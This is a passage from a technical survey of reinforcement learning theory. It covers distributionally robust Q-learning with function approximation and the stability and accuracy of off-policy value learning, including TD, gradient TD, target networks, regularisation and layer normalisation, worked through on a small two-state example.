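A restriction arises even when evaluating a fixed policy on its own data. Without an adversary, least squares converges in this setting because the Bellman operator contracts in the norm weighted by the policy's stationary distribution. An adversary that can make a next state up to C times as likely as in the nominal model can increase the root-mean-square error by a factor of √C, so this argument guarantees a contraction only if γ√C is below 1. At γ = 0.99, C must be below about 1.02, which means the adversary can raise the probability of a next state by at most about 2%.

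Even when the projected iteration converges, its fixed point can rank the actions wrongly. Ma and colleagues show this for a single decision with actions between 0 and 1. The reward is normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for action 0, and mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 for action 1. For any action a in between, the reward is drawn from action 1's distribution with probability a and from action 0's otherwise, so the ordinary expected reward is linear in a.

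The robust reward is a curve because an adversary facing a mixture can also change how often each component occurs. In the paper's example, action 0 has a higher robust value than action 1, but fitting a straight line to the curve reverses their order. The learner would then choose action 1, even though it had computed every action's robust value correctly before the fit.

### Ambiguity sets that match the features

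Ma and colleagues solve this problem by giving the adversary fewer choices. They assume that every transition distribution is a mixture of the same d unknown distributions, with the features φ₁(s,a) to φ_d(s,a) as the mixing weights, and that rewards are linear in the same features. The adversary can alter each of the d distributions within a Kullback–Leibler ball, but not the weights. The set of transition models it can choose from is called a d-rectangular ambiguity set.

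If mᵢ is the worst-case expected value of the next state under distribution i, the robust expectation at (s,a) is the sum over i of φᵢ(s,a) · mᵢ, which is linear in the features for any current value estimate. The linear class is therefore Bellman complete for the robust operator, and each round only has to estimate the d values mᵢ.

Ma and colleagues prove an error bound of order √(d/N) for d features and N trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the horizon, when the data cover every feature direction at every step. A pessimistic version of their method needs only sufficient coverage of the optimal policy, but its error bound is d times as large. With 100 features, it would need 10,000 times as many trajectories to match the first bound. Ma and colleagues also extend the guarantees to transitions that are only approximately linear.

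Both results bound the shortfall in the policy's robust return, averaged over starting states, but neither bounds the sup-norm error of the values. The values should still be easier to control here than in most other settings. Because the mixing weights are non-negative and add up to 1, an error of at most ε in each mᵢ changes the expectation by at most ε at every state-action pair, as with Gordon's averagers. This requires a strong assumption, which applies to the whole environment and not just to Q*.

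### Frozen targets for every discount factor

Mandal and colleagues drop the linear model of the environment and the restriction on γ. Their method learns from a single run of a fixed behaviour policy, without a simulator.

They first have to deal with a bias in the targets. For a TV ball, the worst-case expected value equals

δ · (lowest value of any state) + max over λ of { E[min(V(s′), λ)] − δλ }

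so the learner can search for one number λ instead of a whole distribution. In the earlier example with values of 0 and 10, the best λ is 10, which gives 0.5 · 10 − 0.2 · 10 = 3. But a learner that optimises λ separately for each observed next state gets 0 when the value is 0 and 8 when it is 10. The average is 4, so half of the intended reduction from 5 to 3 is missing. More transitions do not help, because the learner has chosen λ after seeing the outcome.

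The algorithm of Mandal and colleagues therefore makes λ a linear function of the state and action, and learns it alongside Q:

1. It freezes a copy of the Q-function and clips its values to between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), the possible range for rewards between −1 and 1.
2. For each new transition, it takes a large step to improve λ and a smaller step to move Q towards the robust target. It uses the average of the recent λ parameters, which reduces the noise.
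3. After K transitions, it copies the new Q-function into the frozen one and starts again.

Freezing the targets turns each round into an ordinary regression, which converges even though T_rob followed by a projection may not contract. After T rounds,

expected sup-norm error ≤ γᵀ · (initial error) + (accumulated error of the fits) + E/(1 − γ)

This bound on the distance to Q_rob holds for every γ below 1. The last term contains the approximation error E, which is the largest sup-norm gap between T_rob Q and the function obtained by projecting T_rob Q onto the class and then clipping it, over all clipped functions Q in the class.

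The theorem requires the behaviour policy to keep visiting every state-action pair. It also requires κ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ, to be positive, so that the data cover every feature direction. With enough data, the accumulated error of the fits falls to about √6 · γ/((1 − γ)κ) times the error of the linear approximation for λ. Since the feature vectors have length at most 1, κ cannot exceed 1/d. With d = 100 features and γ = 0.99, the approximation error for λ is multiplied by at least 24,000, while E is multiplied by 100.

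### What clipping does to the two-state example

The bound is uniform over all pairs, but E is small only if the class is close to complete. Realizability is not enough, as the two-state example shows if we change the rewards to 0.98 in state 1 and −0.02 in state 2. With γ = 0.99, the true values are −1 and −2, which w = −1 represents exactly. These are also the robust values, because state 2 is already the worst next state.

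Suppose δ = 0.1 and the learner starts at w = 0, as the algorithm of Mandal and colleagues does. This chain never returns to state 1, so a single run would not meet their condition on the data. Even with equally weighted states and exact fits, the first round moves w to 0.188, away from −1. The weight w keeps growing until clipping takes effect, then settles at about 57. The clipped estimates are 57 and 100, so the sup-norm error is 102.

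This is consistent with the theorem, because E is about 40 here and the bound is about 4,000. Clipping alone guarantees an error of at most 200. With frozen targets and clipping, the algorithm converges to a wrong answer instead of diverging, and the adversary has not corrected that answer.

### Total variation and chi-square

For the TV ball, Mandal and colleagues show that the number of transitions needed to get within ε of the limit set by the approximation errors grows as ε⁻⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore takes about 16 times as much data. The exponent comes partly from a kink in min(V, λ). Their analysis requires smooth gradients, so they replace the kink with a smooth curve. They make the curve sharper as K grows, so the smoothing error shrinks as K^(−1/4).

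Robust methods also use χ² balls. A χ² adversary can only reweight next states that already have positive probability, so it cannot change a deterministic transition, whatever the radius. Every transition of the machine is deterministic, so Q_rob equals Q* there, and χ² robust training is the same as ordinary training. A rare row with 1% of the data still gets 1% of the weight.

A total variation (TV) adversary can send the system to states that the nominal model never reaches from a given state-action pair, so the learner needs the lowest value of any state. Finding it can require a pass over all states and actions, but one pass per round is enough because the targets are frozen.

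*Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids the search for λ for small Kullback–Leibler balls by approximating the worst-case expectation as the mean minus √(2δ) times the standard deviation. The algorithm keeps running averages of the next state's value and its square, so each update needs only one new sample per pair. The error shrinks at the usual n^(−1/2) rate, but this result holds only for tables, and the proof requires γ(1 + √(2δ)) to be below 1. At γ = 0.99, that limits δ to about 0.00005, although Wang and Zhang report that the results often hold for much larger values.

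### Neural networks that could satisfy the equation

*Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* deals with continuous states and neural networks. Its ambiguity set is a Sinkhorn ball, a smoothed version of the Wasserstein ball. The paper proves that exact iteration of the robust operator converges uniformly, with the error shrinking by a factor of γ per round.

The paper then uses the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function everywhere on a closed and bounded set. Q_rob is continuous under the paper's assumptions, so if the state space is bounded, then for any ε > 0 some network is within ε of Q_rob at every state-action pair. That network's robust Bellman error is at most (1 + γ)ε, so there are networks whose worst robust Bellman error is arbitrarily small. Conversely, as with the ordinary Bellman error, any network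 whose robust Bellman error is below b everywhere is within b/(1 − γ) of Q_rob.

The proof shows, without using any data, that a network with arbitrarily small approximation error exists, but it does not give a way to find that network. The proposed algorithm, RDQN, minimises mean squared error on transitions from a replay buffer, which does not control the largest error. A further theorem bounds the final error by η/(1 − γ) if every round is accurate to within η at every pair, but the paper says it does not show that RDQN meets this condition.

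RDQN optimises its version of λ separately for each observed transition, so its targets are generally too high, and even a perfect fit to them would be biased. In an experiment with S&P 500 data, this bias was small relative to the robust penalty, especially for policies that bet on prices rising. That result is reassuring for this application, but it does not bound the error at every state. Unlike ordinary DQN, RDQN must also evaluate the reward function at hypothetical next states.

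### The data must cover the adversary's choices

Robust fitted Q-iteration computes each round's targets with T_rob. Panaganti and colleagues (2022) do this with a total variation ball as the ambiguity set. The earlier analysis of average errors carries over if we also fix the adversary's choice at each step, but the concentrability coefficient must cover the states that a policy reaches under any transitions in the ambiguity set.

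This can require much better data coverage. With δ = 0.1, a TV adversary can put 10% of the probability on the least valuable state at every step. If that state makes up 0.01% of the data, the density ratio is at least 1,000, even if no policy visits the state often in the nominal environment. Making the policy robust can therefore increase the need for worst-case training of the value function, because states that hardly affect Q* can strongly affect Q_rob.

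An online learner faces the same difficulty because it can explore only the nominal environment. If a TV adversary can scrap the machine, which never happens during training, the learner cannot observe the value of a scrapped machine. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, therefore restrict the adversary to next states that are possible in the nominal model. They note that regret can grow exponentially without this restriction.

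Ghosh and colleagues study several agents with different goals and allow general function classes, including neural networks. For each candidate joint policy, their algorithm learns a function that plays the role of λ, and it favours value functions that nearly satisfy the robust Bellman equation on the data. Over K episodes, regret grows in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors and an error from approximating the λ function. The bound depends on how well errors on past data predict errors under new policies, but not explicitly on the number of states or joint actions. They credit earlier work with a similar result for a single agent.

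*Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear classes with d-rectangular sets, the average loss over K episodes of H steps is of order d²H²/√K. With d = H = 10, reducing the average loss to 1 takes about 100 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Its objective also penalises departures from a reference policy, which changes what counts as optimal.

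Like the regret bounds for GOLF, both results concern the returns of the policies the learner follows, so neither establishes uniform convergence, even to Q_rob.

### A shorter horizon

The adversary does make convergence easier in one setting. Suppose that values cannot be negative and a TV adversary can always send the system to a state known to be worth zero. It will move a fraction δ of the probability there, so only 1 − δ of the future value remains uncertain, and T_rob contracts by a factor of γ(1 − δ) instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9. Ghosh and colleagues describe regret bounds for linear classes that benefit from this, in which min(H, 1/δ) replaces a factor of H.

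If we add such a zero-valued state to the original two-state example and start from a positive weight, each round of least squares multiplies w by 1.2γ(1 − δ). At γ = 0.99, the values converge once δ is above about 0.16. Lowering γ below 5/6 would also make them converge. In both cases, the learner solves a different problem from the one that defines Q*.

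## What keeps value learning stable when the training data are narrow?

Several methods that don't use an adversary keep value learning from diverging. A method is stable if its estimates stay bounded or converge, and accurate if they converge close to the true values, so a stable method can still be inaccurate. Most of the theory covers evaluating a fixed policy, so "true values" here often means that policy's values rather than Q*.

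### A convergent estimate can be badly wrong

After every transition, TD learning moves the weights a small step in the direction of the TD error times the state's features, rather than fitting a new function in each round.

Take the two-state example again, with estimates w and 2w and γ = 0.99, but let the rewards be −0.88 and 0.02, so that the true values are 1.1 and 2. The class can't represent these exactly, but w = 1.033 is off by only 0.067 at each state. If state 1 has weight p in the data, the average TD update moves w in proportion to b − Aw, where

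A = 0.04 − 1.02p and b = A + 0.1p

TD stops moving at the fixed point w = b/A. It moves towards this point if A is positive and away from it if A is negative.

| Weight p on state 1 | A | Does TD converge? | Fixed point w | Largest error at the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0298 | yes | 1.03 | 0.07 |
| 3% | 0.0094 | yes | 1.32 | 0.64 |
| 3.9% | 0.0002 | yes | 18.7 | 35 |
| 50% | −0.47 | no | 0.89 | 0.21 |

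At 3.9%, TD is stable but converges to a useless limit, while at 50% it diverges from a fixed point that is fairly accurate. Kolter (2011) showed in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* that with off-policy data, the error of the TD solution can be unboundedly large even when the function class can represent the true values well.

### Learning from the policy's own data

The 1% in the first row is the discounted share of time that a run from state 1 spends there. On-policy data of this kind are the classical way to get both properties. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that linear TD converges with probability 1 on a single endless run of the policy, if the chain of states is aperiodic and can get from any state to any other. They also proved that the limit's error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best function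 in the class. Both errors are measured in the RMS norm weighted by the policy's stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time it spends in each state.

Pythagoras' theorem gives a smaller factor. Let m be the distance from the true values to their projection onto the class, and let e be the error of the TD limit. The distance from the projection to the limit is at most γe, because a Bellman step shrinks distances by γ in this norm and projection doesn't increase them. The two distances are perpendicular, so e² ≤ m² + γ²e², which gives

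e ≤ m/√(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.99, this bound is about 7.1m instead of 100m, but it only limits the average error across states. With m = 0.01, the RMS error is at most 0.071, but a state visited 0.01% of the time could be off by as much as 7.1.

The theorem does not rule out convergence on other data. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves convergence for reversible chains, which in the long run move from one state to another as often as they move back. The proof requires a condition that links the discount factor γ to how far the data depart from the policy's own distribution.

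For control, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) gave conditions in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* under which linear Q-learning converges with probability 1 while a fixed policy collects the data. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) object in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that such results usually require the fixed policy to be close to the greedy one, which rarely holds when the greedy policy can change at every step.

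### Gradient methods

TD diverges at p = 50% because A is negative, so the update has the wrong sign. Gradient TD methods avoid this by descending the projected Bellman error, which measures the part of the Bellman error that the features can express. With one weight, this error is (b − Aw)²/C, where C = 4 − 3p is the mean squared feature. Its gradient moves w in proportion to

A(b − Aw)/C

If A is negative, the two minus signs cancel, so w moves towards the fixed point for any p at which A is not zero. The formula multiplies two expectations, which creates the double-sampling problem. Gradient TD avoids this by learning a running estimate of (b − Aw)/C in a second set of weights.

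When the TD fixed point exists and the step sizes are suitable, these methods converge to it for a fixed policy. This improves stability but doesn't make the fixed point more accurate, so they converge to the good solution at p = 50% and also to the one that is off by 35 at p = 3.9%.

Gradient TD methods can also be very slow. In the on-policy row, A/C is about 1/133, so gradient TD moves about 133 times more slowly than TD with the same step size. Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024) calculated long-run convergence rates on Baird's counterexample in *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*. TD's error grows by 12% per update. The gradient method GTD2 needs about 154,000 updates to halve its error, compared with 36,000 for minimising the squared Bellman error directly and 180 for TD with a target network. These figures depend on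 the step sizes. *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023) reports that another gradient method, TDC, reached an error below 0.01 after 100,000 iterations on the same example, while averaged off-policy TD diverged.

*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) ranks gradient TD and emphatic TD as the two most important solutions to the deadly triad for policy evaluation. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) introduced emphatic TD, which keeps the ordinary update but reweights the states. A state's weight is its share of the data plus the discounted weight of the states that use its value in their targets. With equal data in the two-state example, state 1 has weight 0.5 and state 2 has 99.5, so state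 1's share falls to 0.5%. TD then converges, with a largest error of 0.09. Worst-case regression instead raised state 1's share to 67%.

The guarantee is weaker for control. Zhang and colleagues note that Greedy-GQ, a gradient version of Q-learning, converges only to a stationary point of its objective, which may not be a minimum.

### Target networks and a penalty on the weights

A target network is a slowly changing copy of the value function that supplies the targets, so each stretch of training is an ordinary regression. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes it as changing the path the estimates take but not where they end up. If the repeated regression diverges, so does learning with a target network. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* that in the two-state example the copy only slows the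 divergence.

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, prove convergence even for non-linear functions and off-policy data, under regularity conditions and with a well-tuned update frequency. Che and colleagues object that not every data distribution meets the condition. In the two-state example, the condition requires the growth factor γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p) to be below 1, which at γ = 0.99 again means p below 3.9%.

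So a target network needs help. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) adds truncation, which keeps the values bounded much as clipping did in robust Q-learning. Zhang and colleagues add a ridge penalty, η times the squared length of the weight vector. For policy evaluation, they prove that the weights converge with probability 1 to the solution of

(A + ηI)w = b

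where A is now a matrix and I is the identity. The data must come from a policy that keeps visiting every state-action pair, the features must be linearly independent, and the feature vectors must be small relative to √η. The learner also projects the target weights onto a large ball.

In the two-state example with p = 50%, the repeated regression converges once η exceeds 0.47. Its limit is w = −0.42/(η − 0.47).

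| Penalty η | Limit w | Estimates for states 1 and 2 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −14 | −14, −28 | 30 |
| 1 | −0.79 | −0.79, −1.58 | 3.6 |
| 5 | −0.09 | −0.09, −0.19 | 2.2 |
| all estimates zero | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Every regularisation penalty large enough to stabilise learning gives value estimates with the wrong sign, which are worse than no learning. Che and colleagues cite earlier work that found such solutions.

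Zhang and colleagues bound the error by a term proportional to η plus a multiple of the class's approximation error. If we ignore that this chain never returns to state 1, the bound is about 43 at best, while an estimate of zero has an error of only 2.3 in the same norm.

The penalty is more useful when A is close to zero. At p = 3.9%, a penalty of η = 0.03 reduces the largest error from 35 to 1.7. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in an example by Kolter. Without a penalty, the error grew without limit as one state's share of the data approached about 71%. The error still spiked at η = 0.01 but stayed bounded at 0.02 and 0.03.

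Zhang and colleagues' theorem for Q-learning allows the data-collecting policy to change at every step and to differ arbitrarily from the greedy policy. It again guarantees convergence to a regularised fixed point, but doesn't bound the distance from that point to Q*. Its limit on feature size can also be very strict. In experiments on Baird's example, Q-learning with a target network converged even without a penalty (η = 0), while standard Q-learning diverged even with a mild one. Zhang and colleagues leave open when η can be zero in general, though the two-state example shows that some problems require a penalty.

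### More weights than data points

Che and colleagues remove the projection instead. They use a linear model with more weights than distinct state-action pairs in the data, so the regression can match every target exactly. This alone doesn't guarantee stability, as Baird's example shows, because TD takes only a small step toward the targets before they change. If a target network keeps the targets fixed for long enough, each round of training matches them closely and behaves like a tabular update.

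Transitions to pairs with no data of their own remain a problem. The value of such a pair is a weighted sum of the fitted values at the pairs in the data. Convergence is guaranteed if the absolute values of the weights in each sum add up to at most 1, much as with averagers. In the two-state example, data from state 1 alone violate this condition because V(2) is 2 · V(1), which gives a weight of 2.

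Complete runs of an episodic task satisfy the condition because every next state-action pair is either in the data or ends the episode. When another policy collected the runs, each update also needs a correction for how likely the evaluated policy was to take the next action. On a small navigation task with data from random behaviour, the usual correction varied so much that learning diverged, but a normalised version was stable.

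The limit doesn't depend on how often each pair occurs in the data. The sup-norm error bound has three parts: sampling error, the part of the best weight vector that the data don't determine, and 2/(1 − γ) times the approximation error of the class. All three grow if the model extrapolates strongly.

If the data cover every pair, the values converge exactly to those of the policy. But a model with more independent weights than state-action pairs can represent any set of values, so this is the guarantee of a table at the cost of a table. The sampling term also resembles a table's. It is governed by the number of visits n to the rarest pair in the data:

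sampling error ≤ √(ln(2k|A|/δ)/n)/(1 − γ)²

Here k is the number of distinct pairs, |A| is the number of actions, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The model is assumed not to magnify errors as it extrapolates. With γ = 0.99, k = 1,000, four actions and δ = 5%, about 1.2 billion visits to the rarest pair are enough to keep the error to at most 1. This is an upper bound, so fewer may suffice.

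For Q-learning, Che and colleagues take the maximum only over actions that appear in the data. Suppose the owner has never repaired the machine when it was worn. The three covered rows then converge to (7, 3.5, 2) instead of their true values, (8, 4, 3). These estimates would be optimal if the worn machine offered only one action. Extrapolation fills in the missing row, repairing a worn machine.

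### How often deep Q-learning diverges

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured stability in deep networks on 57 Atari games. They varied the size of the network, how strongly replay favoured large TD errors, and the number of real rewards in each target before the estimated value was used. They also compared four ways of computing the target, with and without a target network. They ran each of the 336 resulting settings three times per game for about 20 million frames.

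With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100 in magnitude. Soft divergence means that an estimate exceeds this bound. No run diverged without bound, but estimates often rose above a million before falling back below 100. Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning and was rarest with a target network. The next table shows how the rate for plain Q-learning changed.

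| Change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 rewards per target | 94% | 21% |
| From small to larger networks | 53% | 67% |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% | 77% |

Longer targets help because they discount the estimate more. In the two-state example with equal weights, using n rewards per target reduces the growth factor from 1.2γ to 1.2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is below 1 when n is at least 19. That example has no choice of actions, but in a game the additional rewards depend on the actions the data-collecting policy took, so the values being learned are no longer exactly Q*.

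The result for larger networks surprised van Hasselt and colleagues, who had expected more flexible networks to behave more like tables. Larger networks still produced the best scores.

The prioritisation result is the most relevant to worst-case training. Double Q-learning, in which one network picks the next action and another evaluates it, was far more stable, but strong prioritisation raised its rate of soft divergence from 2% to 23%. Importance-sampling corrections reduced this divergence somewhat. Strong prioritisation was also associated with lower scores. The original results for prioritised replay suggest that a moderate emphasis on large errors may still be useful.

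These figures measure stability, so an estimate of 90 for a state worth 5 doesn't count as soft divergence. In some runs, the agent's estimates were near 1,000 and it still played reasonably well, presumably because the errors didn't change the ranking of the actions.

### Layer normalisation

Target networks delay learning, and a large replay buffer takes memory. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and Ellis (2024) therefore look for a way to keep training stable without either. Their parallelised Q-learning relies on layer normalisation, which rescales a network layer's outputs to have mean 0 and variance 1 separately for each input.

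If the last hidden layer has n units, its rescaled output always has length √n. The estimated value is then at most √n times the length of the final weight vector (plus any constant term), however far the input is from the data. This limits the extrapolation that makes off-policy learning diverge.

A crude version in the two-state example divides each state's feature by its own size, so both features become 1. Each round then multiplies any deviation from the fixed point by γ, and the values converge for every p. But with the rewards from the start of this section and p = 50%, both estimates converge to −43, when the true values are 1.1 and 2. The rescaled class can only represent equal values, and the best of these would be off by 0.45. A real network has many features and loses much less when it rescales them, but the example shows that value learning can be provably stable and still inaccurate,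 so accuracy has to be measured separately.

Gradient corrections may also keep value learning stable with deep networks. In the control experiments of *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020), a corrected Q-learning method called QC learned very slowly. Regularising the correction made the method stable and insensitive to the step size. Target networks made ordinary Q-learning worse on these tasks.

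### Adding a worst-case objective

On-policy TD combines poorly with adversarial reweighting, which makes the data off-policy and removes the convergence guarantee. The over-parameterised method reaches the same limit for all positive weights, so reweighting can't worsen or improve the result, but it could save time. With 1,000 distinct pairs in the data, perpendicular feature vectors of length 1 and a step size of 1, Che and colleagues' formula requires about 87,000 updates between copies when the rarest pair has 0.01% of the weight, and about 8,700 when all pairs have equal weight.

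The adversary may increase the ridge penalty the learner needs to guarantee convergence. If it raises the weight on state 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, the penalty that guarantees convergence rises from 0.47 to 0.64. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Che and colleagues used a worst-case loss in their regressions. CAR-DQN combines a target network with softmax weights on large errors, but its experiments measured scores under attack, not the accuracy of its values.

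Kolter's remedy for inaccurate TD solutions also reweights the samples, but to make the solution reliable rather than to emphasise large errors. Restricting the ambiguity set to weightings that keep A well above zero would prevent the adversary from destabilising the fit. In the two-state example, this would mean capping the weight on state 1 at, say, 2%.

Gradient TD is the most natural method to combine with robust training, because its objective already contains an adversary. The projected Bellman error is the square of the largest value of E[f · (TD error)] over weight functions f that are linear in the features and have a mean square of at most 1. This is the minimax objective for Bellman errors with a very restricted adversary. At p = 3.9% and w = 18.7, the Bellman error is about −17.5 at state 1 and 0.35 at state 2. The only available weight functions are multiples of (1, 2), which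 make the two errors cancel, so the projected Bellman error is zero.

An adversary that could weight each state separately would find the error of 17.5. Minimising the largest Bellman error gives w = 0.9, which is off by 0.2 at both states for every p strictly between 0 and 1. This error is three times the smallest the class allows, but far below 35. But with many states, such an adversary again needs a lot of data, and for control the objective is still non-convex.
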